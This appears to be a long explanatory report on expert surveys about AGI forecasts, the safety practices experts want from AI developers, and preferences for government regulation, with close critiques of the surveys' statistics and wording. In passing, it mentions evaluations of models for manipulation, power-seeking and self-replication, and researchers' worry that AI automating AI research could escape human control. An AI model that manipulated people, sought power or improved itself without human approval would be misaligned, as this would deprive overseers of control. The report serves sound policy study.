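- Chloe answers 95% and 90%, which gives about 86%.

The group's medians are 80% and 50%, the same as the panel's, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median of the three overall chances is Ben's 25%. With other combinations of answers, that median could be higher than 40%. The institute could calculate the panel's exact figure by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

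### The dispute over "rapid progress"

LEAP had already had problems with a question about what panellists would say. In its first wave, in 2025, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The organisers asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for actual progress by that date.

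The original report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), presented the average answer for the rapid scenario as a "23% chance". Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows how far an expert's probability for a scenario can differ from the share of panellists she expects to choose it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who gives 23% as the expected share believes rapid progress has only about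 a 4% chance. These assumptions are invented, but converting the published 23% into a probability requires some assumptions of this kind.

Respondents may also have been confused. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster who took part later admitted that he had misread it. So some of the answers may be probabilities after all, and there is no way to tell which.

The institute corrected the report and its announcement of the panel, which now give the result as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself, because they can score predictions about a vote and reward accuracy, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the report's five main findings each had several pieces of evidence and that the error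 did not affect them much. titotal accepted this, as the dispute concerned one question out of 18, but thought that question was the one most readers would care about.

Bouchard's other main objection was that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress and the question offered nothing lower. This could have led respondents to treat substantial progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that respondents had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow". He also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both replies are reasonable, but only an experiment comparing the question with and without a lower option could show whether adding one would have changed the answers.

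*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, used similar scenarios but fixed the problem with vote shares by asking respondents for their own probabilities. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance by 2030. The lowest option was still the slow scenario, so Bouchard's objection to the choice of scenarios applies here too.

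### AGI as a better scientist

Other surveys define AGI much more narrowly or ask a different kind of question about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists, whatever else it can do. Field wanted a concrete standard that would still fit various ideas of superhuman AI. A system that met this standard but could not run a payroll would fail LEAP's definition. Doing every office job as well as a strong professional would not satisfy Field's definition if the system did research less well than the best scientists.

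Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, mostly from academics. He asked when people should build AGI, rather than when it would arrive, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and found little agreement. 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it.

Those percentages apply to machines that outdo the best scientists. Someone who thinks such machines are far off could still worry that AI will replace most office workers within a few years. The result also depends on who replied. Academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86 on a five-point scale of agreement that AGI is too distant to worry about.

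### What to check before quoting a date

Policymakers should read the question as respondents saw it, because even careful summaries get it wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to ignore adoption. They also attach Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to the 2023 survey. A reader who relied on that definition would think the survey's 2047 forecast was for machines that match a typical person in most professions, when it was for machines that beat human workers at every task.

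Reusing the name HLMI for different events can also create a false trend. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040, and researchers a decade later gave 2047, but the later survey asked about an event that was harder to achieve, so the difference doesn't mean that experts became more pessimistic. Comparisons over time are safer when the same people answer the same question twice. LEAP did this with a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact on society by 2040, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average among experts who took part both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

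Readers can also mistake a forecast probability for a share of experts. Field writes that in the surveys by Grace's organisation, the median expert answered 2061 and "10% answered 2026". But those surveys reported the year in which the combined forecast reached a 10% chance, not the share of experts who named a year. The 2061 figure matches the 2016 survey, and the 2023 survey had already replaced it with 2047. For LEAP's forecast, it is worth checking whether a year assumes that AGI will arrive at all.

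Forecasts can go out of date before the next survey. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Ten months later, according to the AGI Society's review of Astra, OpenAI disclosed an AI model's proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

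Finally, the event being forecast has to be relevant to the decision the forecast informs. A safety regulator needs to know when a dangerous ability might first exist, perhaps inside one company. A labour ministry needs to know when employers will use the technology and what will happen to jobs, which a date for AGI doesn't reveal. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, a large drop that would still leave most adults in the labour force.

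"Experts expect AGI by 2047" fails most of these checks. An accurate version would be "In October 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption."

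## Which safety practices do experts want AI developers to adopt?

Experts who disagree about what AGI is and when it will arrive mostly agree on what its developers should do. They want companies to assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check the work. The main evidence is a survey of 51 people in 2023, and respondents to a larger survey in 2024 favoured similar practices. Neither survey measured how much delay or expense respondents would accept for the sake of these practices.

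### A survey of 50 practices

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, invited a purposive sample of 92 specialists in AI safety and governance to rate 50 practices. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them (55%) replied. The respondents included 25 people who worked at AI developers, 13 academics and 13 people from think tanks and other non-profits, and they could name more than one sector.

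The questionnaire began by defining AGI as systems that "reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks". It defined "AGI labs" as organisations with the stated goal of building such systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus companies doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. Respondents did not have to give their own definition of AGI or say whether they thought anyone would ever build it.

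Respondents then rated statements about what AGI labs should do, from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (2). They could also answer "I don't know", which did not count toward the average. Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

The average rating was 1.39, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85% of respondents agreed that developers should adopt each practice. All but one practice had the support of more than half of those who rated it, and respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings.

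### The most and least popular practices

The five practices with the highest averages each had the support of 98% of respondents:

- In a pre-deployment risk assessment, a developer works out what could go wrong with a model, how likely and how serious that would be, and whether to release the model.
- In dangerous capability evaluations, testers find out whether the model can do things such as manipulate people, seek power or help someone misuse it.
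- In a third-party model audit, an outside body examines the model before release.
- Usage restrictions limit who can use the model, what they can use it for and whether it can access the internet.
- In red teaming, outside specialists attack the model as a malicious user might, to find its weaknesses.

The practices are meant to work together. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model can help a novice write malware. In the risk assessment, the developer would estimate how many people might use it this way and the damage they could do. The developer might then restrict the relevant features to vetted customers and ask a red team to try to bypass the restriction. An auditor could check whether the evaluation was thorough and whether the restriction worked.

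Monitoring deployed systems and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it also had 98% support, with slightly lower averages.

The five practices with the lowest averages all had more supporters than opponents.

| Practice | Average | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed | Didn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
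| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Usage restrictions | 1.80 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Red teaming | 1.76 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Notifying a government body before release | 0.90 | 37 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 51 |
| Notifying people whom a model will harm | 0.89 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| Letting other developers' researchers scrutinise a model | 0.72 | 23 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39 |
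| Avoiding capability jumps | 0.64 | 21 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 37 |
| Notifying other developers before release | 0.44 | 16 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 38 |

Two of the three least popular practices involve cooperation between competitors. The survey didn't collect respondents' reasons, but 21 of the people invited to take it attended a workshop where participants mentioned competition law as one obstacle to such cooperation. Schuett and colleagues suspect that some respondents thought notifying other developers was unrealistic. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they think is unlikely to be a coincidence. This is weak evidence that either company notified the other, since one may have rushed to match the other's date.

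Avoiding capability jumps means not releasing a model that is "much more capable than any existing models". The statement gave no threshold for "much more capable", which would have made it hard to apply to GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize considered that model a step change, but other testers did not consider it a major advance overall.

### What a percentage means in a survey this small

Five of 38 people (13.2%) disagreed with notifying other developers. If three of them had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" instead, the figure would have been about 5%. The 38 were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 27%.

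Notifying other developers came last because few people felt strongly about it. Only four strongly agreed, while eleven were neutral and six didn't know. More people, seven out of 51, disagreed with not open-sourcing powerful models unless developers can show it is safe, but that practice had a much higher average, 1.25, because 29 people strongly agreed.

The order of the leading practices isn't meaningful. One person strongly disagreed with red teaming, and if that person had strongly agreed, red teaming would have moved from fifth place to third.

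The overall support for the leading practices is much more robust. Even if all 41 people who did not reply opposed them, 50 of the 92 people invited, or 54%, would still be in favour. This does not show whether Schuett and colleagues invited the right people.

### Were developers' own staff the most supportive?

Schuett and colleagues report that respondents from AI developers gave an average rating of 1.54, significantly higher than the averages of 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The statistics don't justify their inference that people closer to the technology support the practices more. That would have been encouraging, because these are the people who would have to carry out the practices.

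Schuett and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs each member of one group with each member of the other and counts the pairs in which the first group's member gives the higher answer, with ties counting as half. With 25 staff and 13 academics, there are 325 pairs, so U can't exceed 325. The reported value is 325,295, so the test must have compared individual ratings instead of people, with up to 1,250 ratings from staff and 650 from academics.

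That is a problem because the test assumes every rating is independent. Someone who likes one safety practice will probably like the next, so 50 ratings from one person contain much less information than one rating each from 50 people. Suppose two of the 13 academics distrusted voluntary measures and ticked "somewhat disagree" throughout. The test would treat their answers as 100 separate pieces of evidence about academics, although they came from only two people. This makes a difference between groups look far more certain than it is. It would be better to average each person's ratings first and then compare the other group's 25 averages with the academics' 13.

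The comparison between staff and civil society also seems to contain an error. The reported U is 1,106,715, but the maximum would be 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 even if everyone had rated all 50 practices.

The size of the gap is doubtful too. The paper's appendix gives each group's average for every practice. Averaged across all 50 practices, these are about 1.42 for staff and 1.39 for everyone else, which is almost no gap. The main text, however, gives the staff average as 1.54. The appendix leaves out a few respondents, but none from the staff group, which has 25 people in both places, so its average should not differ this much. Schuett and colleagues withheld respondents' sectors to protect anonymity, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

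It is still safe to conclude that all three groups supported most of the practices. The claim that developers' staff supported them most strongly is not good evidence that companies will adopt them voluntarily.

The groups may have differed more on particular practices. Staff rated pausing development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities at 1.36 on average, compared with 1.91 for everyone else. They also gave lower ratings to notifying governments (0.55 against 1.23) but higher ratings to letting other developers' researchers scrutinise their models (1.22 against 0.25). None of these differences was statistically significant, and only about 30 people rated the last practice.

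### The Unjournal's objections

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the survey in May 2025. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report that both evaluators rated the paper highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest involving the second evaluation. The evaluators mainly criticized the sample, the choice of practices and the vagueness of the statements.

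The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) says that people who already cared about safety may have been over-represented among the survey's respondents. *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in agi safety*, a LessWrong post that quotes both evaluators, reports that more than 40% of respondents worked at AI developers. These are different sources of bias, because safety specialists are likely to support safety measures in general, while employees may favour whatever their company already does.

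That second possibility matters because Schuett and colleagues took some of the practices from what developers were already doing or planning. One evaluator points out that developers' staff may therefore just have approved of their own companies' practices. The choice of practices also limited which ones could rank highest. When asked what was missing, respondents suggested 50 more practices, including protection for whistleblowers. Nobody knows how whistleblower protection would have ranked in 2023, but it did well when a later survey included it.

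The most serious criticism is that respondents could agree in principle without considering the drawbacks. An evaluator asks whether they would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. The survey can't show this, because someone who favours a two-day audit and someone who favours a six-month audit that could block a release could both tick "strongly agree".

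An evaluator also objects to the paper's conclusion that developers need to improve their risk management, because a survey of opinions cannot show what companies do. That is true, but the conclusion depends less on the survey than on a search of public information, in which Schuett and colleagues found no sign that any of the developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team.

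The LessWrong post includes no reply from Schuett and colleagues, but their paper had already addressed some of these points. They acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew and that those who replied may not have been typical of everyone invited. They also suspected the abstract wording had increased agreement, but called this "a feature, not a bug", because broad support gives people a starting point for working out the details. That is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it also means that the 98% is not evidence of support for a particular audit law.

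### A second survey, about systemic risks

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked a more specific question and did not mention AGI. They selected models using a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which European Union law uses to identify general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Models that met the threshold at the time probably included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

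| | Schuett and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April–May 2023 | August 2024 |
| Replies | 51 of 92 invited | 76 of 303 invited |
| From industry | At least 25 people | About six people |
| Number of practices | 50 | 27 |
| Question | Should developers do this? | Would this effectively reduce a particular risk? |

Respondents judged each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Uuk and colleagues used both results to identify eight priorities.

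| Measure | Share who agreed it would be effective, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's own tests | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Governance structures focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
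| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents included third-party audits among their ten choices, more than chose any other measure. Because respondents had to choose, the survey was more informative than one that let them approve of everything.

Uuk and colleagues also collected about 120 pages of comments, in which experts gave some of the reasons missing from the 2023 survey. Several experts compared incident reporting to the system in aviation, where reports of near misses help prevent accidents. They liked outside audits because auditors have less reason to favour release, but noted that audits have no standard methods and that auditors need expertise and independence. They also valued risk assessments but worried about companies assessing themselves.

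Some practices from the 2023 survey looked weaker in the 2024 survey. In 2023, 33 of 38 people supported "know-your-customer" screening, in which developers check users' identities before giving them access to a powerful model, and nobody opposed it. In 2024, it scored relatively low for effectiveness, and 9% of respondents considered it infeasible, the highest share for any measure. Devoting a significant share of staff to safety had 96% support in 2023, but experts in 2024 were less convinced by measures that relied entirely on a company's internal decisions.

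The second survey has its own bias toward optimism. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, properly carried out and supervised by a capable regulator. Several respondents objected that these were very big "ifs". The finding that at least 91% considered each measure technically feasible may also overstate agreement, because it counts everyone who did not tick "not feasible", including people who may have had no opinion. Uuk and colleagues warn that respondents who believed a measure would work did not necessarily want developers to adopt it, since it might cost too much.

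The two surveys are not fully independent. Dreksler worked on both, and more than half of the 27 measures cite the 2023 survey as a source, which makes similar top choices more likely. But developers' staff made up about half of the first survey's respondents, while people from industry made up only 8% of the second's, and both sets of respondents ranked outside audits and risk assessments highly. Support for these practices therefore doesn't seem to depend on companies endorsing what they already do. Bias toward safety specialists is harder to rule out, because they were also the largest group in the second survey, at 38%.

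### Did the definition of AGI affect the answers?

The term "AGI" probably had little effect on which practices people supported. In 46 of the 50 statements from 2023, it appears only in the phrase "AGI labs", and the statements are about "powerful models", staff or company governance. The other four concern publishing views on the risks of AGI, avoiding hype about it, and adapting security standards and risk-management frameworks to it. Schuett and colleagues write that most of the practices are not inherently about AGI labs, and the 2024 survey, which did not mention AGI, had similar results.

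The definition may have mattered more for timing. The statements did not specify when developers should start, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of the period just before AGI. For example, one statement was that information security should eventually be good enough to keep out other countries' intelligence agencies. An expert who expected AGI in 2030 might have wanted companies to start paying for this immediately, while one who expected it in 2070 might have agreed because the expense was decades away.

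Nobody appears to have tested whether experts' answers depend on the definition they are given. Researchers could do this by giving half the respondents the AGI definition and the other half a compute threshold, then asking both groups about the same practices.

The vagueness of "powerful" is a bigger problem than that of "AGI" for anyone turning the results into rules, because a developer can't tell from the statement on audits which of its models need auditing. Participants in the 2023 workshop listed the lack of agreed definitions for terms such as AGI and general-purpose AI among the obstacles to establishing best practices.

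### Newer studies of responsibility and trade-offs

A larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on who should deal with the risks, but not on which practices they should adopt. Over three Delphi rounds, the experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Responsibility covered a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm.

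Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI received a median of 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert argued that the best place to intervene is "upstream" with companies, as with misinformation on social media. These results support the earlier surveys' focus on developers, but they don't support leaving developers to act alone.

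The experts also estimated how much precautions would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as one causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, they put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if organisations carried on as they were, and at 12% with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. For AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12%.

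These are averages of personal judgments, and Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague. One expert may have imagined outside audits while another imagined a few extra tests, so the results can't show which practice would reduce the risk. They do suggest that experts can support precautions without expecting them to be enough.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, provides some evidence on the trade-offs that the 2023 survey left out. It found that developers often had to reduce risk by limiting the features that made the product an agent, such as its autonomy, tool use and freedom to pursue open-ended goals. They also lacked reliable controls and mature ways to assess the risks.

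In 2023, 98% of experts agreed that developers should set "appropriate" restrictions on powerful models, but they did not have to specify which restrictions were appropriate. For example, a company could make a travel-booking agent safer by requiring the customer to approve every payment. If a trip involved 12 payments, though, the customer might see little point in using the agent.

### Have developers adopted the practices?

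The largest developers now do at least some of what the experts recommended. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they assess new models before release to decide whether extra safeguards are necessary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping with weapons. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after tests for chemical and biological risks gave an early warning.

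Chinese developers have made similar promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess safety before release and carry out red teaming. Outsiders can't easily check whether the companies keep these pledges. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks such as self-replication, but has not published the results.

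Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and manage severe risks. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the number of companies with such a framework had more than doubled, but that it was still uncertain how well the safeguards worked overall.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored the commitments in 12 of these documents against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and many overlap with the practices in the 2023 survey. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard.

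Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting commitments other companies have already made.

The contrast with expert opinion is clearest in company governance. In 2023, 30 of 38 respondents wanted developers to have a chief risk officer, but the median framework scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Of 51 respondents, 44 supported an internal audit team, but seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0% for internal audit. Both are established practices in other industries, so companies can't easily blame the low scores on immature science.

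Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company with a score of 18% may do more or less in practice than it has promised in writing. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite having committed to share its evaluations. The standard was also deliberately ambitious, and the scoring required judgment. SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework, which came third.

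### The commitment to pause

In the 2023 survey, 47 of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This advice is particularly hard to follow because pausing can delay the product developers are competing to release. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Some also measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry as each company uses the others to justify lowering its own.

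Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that changed its commitment to pause, so even the highest score in the assessment applies to a policy that is no longer in force.

Competition could explain why companies are reluctant to make firm commitments that many experts support. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down loses out, while society as a whole benefits from greater safety. Participants in the 2023 workshop had similarly suggested that developers might give up profit for safety only if their rivals did too. The 2024 survey largely avoided this problem by asking respondents to assume that every measure was legally required. The 2023 statement on pausing did not mention competitors, so the 47 people who agreed with it did not have to decide whether a developer should stop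 while its rivals carried on.

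## What do experts want governments to do?

Many experts want governments to set rules for the whole industry, because a developer that pauses alone may lose its place to a rival. In the studies that asked them, they mostly preferred binding rules to self-regulation and wanted companies to disclose more about their most advanced systems. They were divided over fixed limits on what AI may do and over restricting larger models.

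There is less evidence about experts' views on government action than about their views on company practices. The two most detailed studies had 29 and 25 participants. A survey of 350 foreign policy experts asked what they expected to happen, which may differ greatly from what they wanted. The most widely reported number in this debate, 1,171, is a count of signatures on a public statement.

### Binding rules in Europe

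In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report a two-round study of how European specialists think the EU should govern AI. In April 2024, they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second. Twelve answered both, so there were 29 respondents in all, of whom no more than three worked in industry.

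Most of the questions were about AI systems in general, which the EU's AI Act covers. A few were specifically about larger, more capable models (general-purpose AI or "frontier" systems).

The study was a Policy Delphi, a type of Delphi study designed to map disagreements rather than produce consensus. The organisers described the first-round results only in general terms and let new people join for the second round. The results therefore can't show whether anyone changed their mind after seeing colleagues' views, and the study is best read as two linked surveys.

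Respondents agreed most strongly that the EU should not keep relying on self-regulation. Eighty percent disagreed with continuing to rely on industry standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice for general-purpose AI, while 10% agreed. One respondent said developers had promised the UK government early access to their models for testing but had not provided it. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that a panel with more people from industry might have answered differently.

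Respondents also wanted international rules but did not expect to get them. About 86% considered strong treaties or global governance bodies desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. They had similar doubts about citizens' panels and other ways of involving the public. When they had to rank priorities, however, public participation came last, behind measures such as testing the safety of advanced models and regulating computing power. The ranking is probably a better guide to what respondents would ask a government to do first, because they could call every measure desirable without choosing between them.

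The experts had no clear majority view on the pace of AI development. Asked about a future in which safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on developing and deploying ever larger and more capable models, about 48% found it desirable, 24% found it undesirable and 29% were neutral. Yet 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and almost all of them regretted this. Many of these experts apparently wanted governments to move faster rather than AI development to slow down.

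Twelve of 22 respondents chose the concentration of power in AI companies when asked to pick up to three prominent risks to democratic societies. Only five chose the safety and security of advanced systems. Several respondents therefore favoured stricter antitrust enforcement and public investment in AI. One wanted a European research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, funded with €100 billion over ten years.

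The individual answers show more than the study's consensus labels, because Ojanen and colleagues add together the two most popular neighbouring answers, even if one of them is neutral. They report "high" consensus (82%) that severe restrictions on large models were "neutral to unlikely", but half of those people chose the neutral option, and some of them may have done so because they didn't know.

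### Which rules would last?

The EU wants its AI law to be "future-proof", meaning it stays useful as the technology changes. One common method is a technology-neutral definition, which describes what a system does without naming the technique behind it. For example, a law that covers "systems that make predictions" rather than "neural networks" would still apply if engineers switched to another technique.

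In the second round, 18 people rated how much six features would help the AI Act to last.

| Feature | Rated somewhat or very important | Average (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for the authorities that enforce the law | 15 of 18 | 4.4 |
| Updating the law through secondary legislation | 14 of 18 | 3.9 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 11 of 18 | 3.6 |
| An approach based on levels of risk | 11 of 18 | 3.6 |
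| Setting standards with industry | 10 of 18 | 3.6 |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision | 9 of 18 | 3.4 |

People disagreed about the definition's importance more than its average rating suggests. Six considered it very important and two considered it not important at all. One called a technology-neutral definition of AI a possible "red herring". Another complained that the AI Act's definitions were too broad and ambiguous, although others thought this breadth made the Act flexible.

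Respondents also disagreed on whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would cope with increasingly capable general-purpose systems. About 34% thought it likely, 24% thought it unlikely, and 43% were neutral. The approach sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do, which is difficult for a model with thousands of possible uses. One respondent was hopeful because the final law deals with such models partly through separate rules.

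Ojanen and colleagues conclude that lasting regulation depends more on enforcement than on the law's scope or technical details. The ratings support this only as a description of the panel's opinion, and several respondents mentioned weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law. But respondents did not have to choose between a good definition and a well-funded regulator, and each is of limited use without the other. If a law applies only to models on the market, hiring 100 more inspectors will not let the regulator examine a model that a company keeps for its own use. The panel also included officials from the European Commission and Parliament, who may be more likely than others to favour funding European regulators.

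Governments could also avoid defining what an AI system can do by regulating the inputs to AI. About 58% of the experts agreed that the EU should proactively regulate infrastructure, computing power and chips, while 21% disagreed. This was too little agreement to meet the study's lowest threshold for consensus. The team warns that such rules could quickly become obsolete if developers learn to build capable models with less computing power.

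### Red lines for automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about a much more specific development, AI systems that automate AI research. The worry is that such systems could help build better ones, which would build better ones still, until progress became too fast for people to control.

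The team had invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had worked at one before, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry and from non-profits. The interviewers counted systems that could "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", and defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed it.

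Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole, because the team found 15 of the participants through papers and workshops, many on closely related subjects, and the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. According to Tech Brew, 54% of the same researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse.

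The two results are compatible, because a researcher can see automated research as an urgent risk even if they don't expect human extinction or don't consider it their main worry. The larger survey also took place in summer 2024, before the release of models trained to reason at length. But a minister who heard only from the 25 interviewees would get a very different impression of the profession than the larger survey gives.

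The interviewees were split on whether governments should set red lines. Those in favour and those against both saw practical problems:

- A precise limit can miss the danger. A score on a particular benchmark is easy to check, but a model could pass it harmlessly or be dangerous without reaching it.
- A vague limit is hard to enforce. An international group of scientists has declared that "no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". It is unclear whether that covers an AI system that makes a small improvement to the software used to train its successor.
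- Compliance is hard to verify. One researcher at a frontier company called it "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement might require unacceptable surveillance.
- The timing is hard to get right. A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would not help.

One former employee of a frontier company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Red lines are crude and will sometimes stop harmless work, but the best argument for them is that a company under pressure can't easily argue its way out of them.

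Critics of red lines often preferred transparency. They suggested that companies should have to report their progress in automating research, give outsiders more information about systems they use internally, and keep people in meaningful control. Field and colleagues write in their summary that almost all participants favoured such measures. In their detailed results, five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. These findings are compatible, because someone can want both reporting and red lines, but they don't show that nearly everyone would choose reporting instead.

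Internal use matters because many legal duties begin when a company releases a product. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, four expected companies to release them, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. (The paper's summary gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies to keep more of these systems internal.) The most common reasons given for keeping models internal were that a company would not want to help its competitors and could earn more by using scarce computing power for its own research.

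These counts are approximate, so the interviews are more useful for their arguments than for their numbers. One researcher developed the categories alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. Nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

### What foreign policy experts expect

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, covers a larger group with a different background. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts how they thought frontier AI would be governed in 2035.

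More than 80% of the experts expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The experts considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely way to get binding rules.

These are predictions rather than preferences. An expert who expects governments to act only after an accident presumably does not want them to wait for one. The Council on Foreign Relations says the results show agreement that "governance is failing", which slightly overstates what a forecast for 2035 can support. A fragmented system of national rules could also work reasonably well, although most of these experts evidently doubted it.

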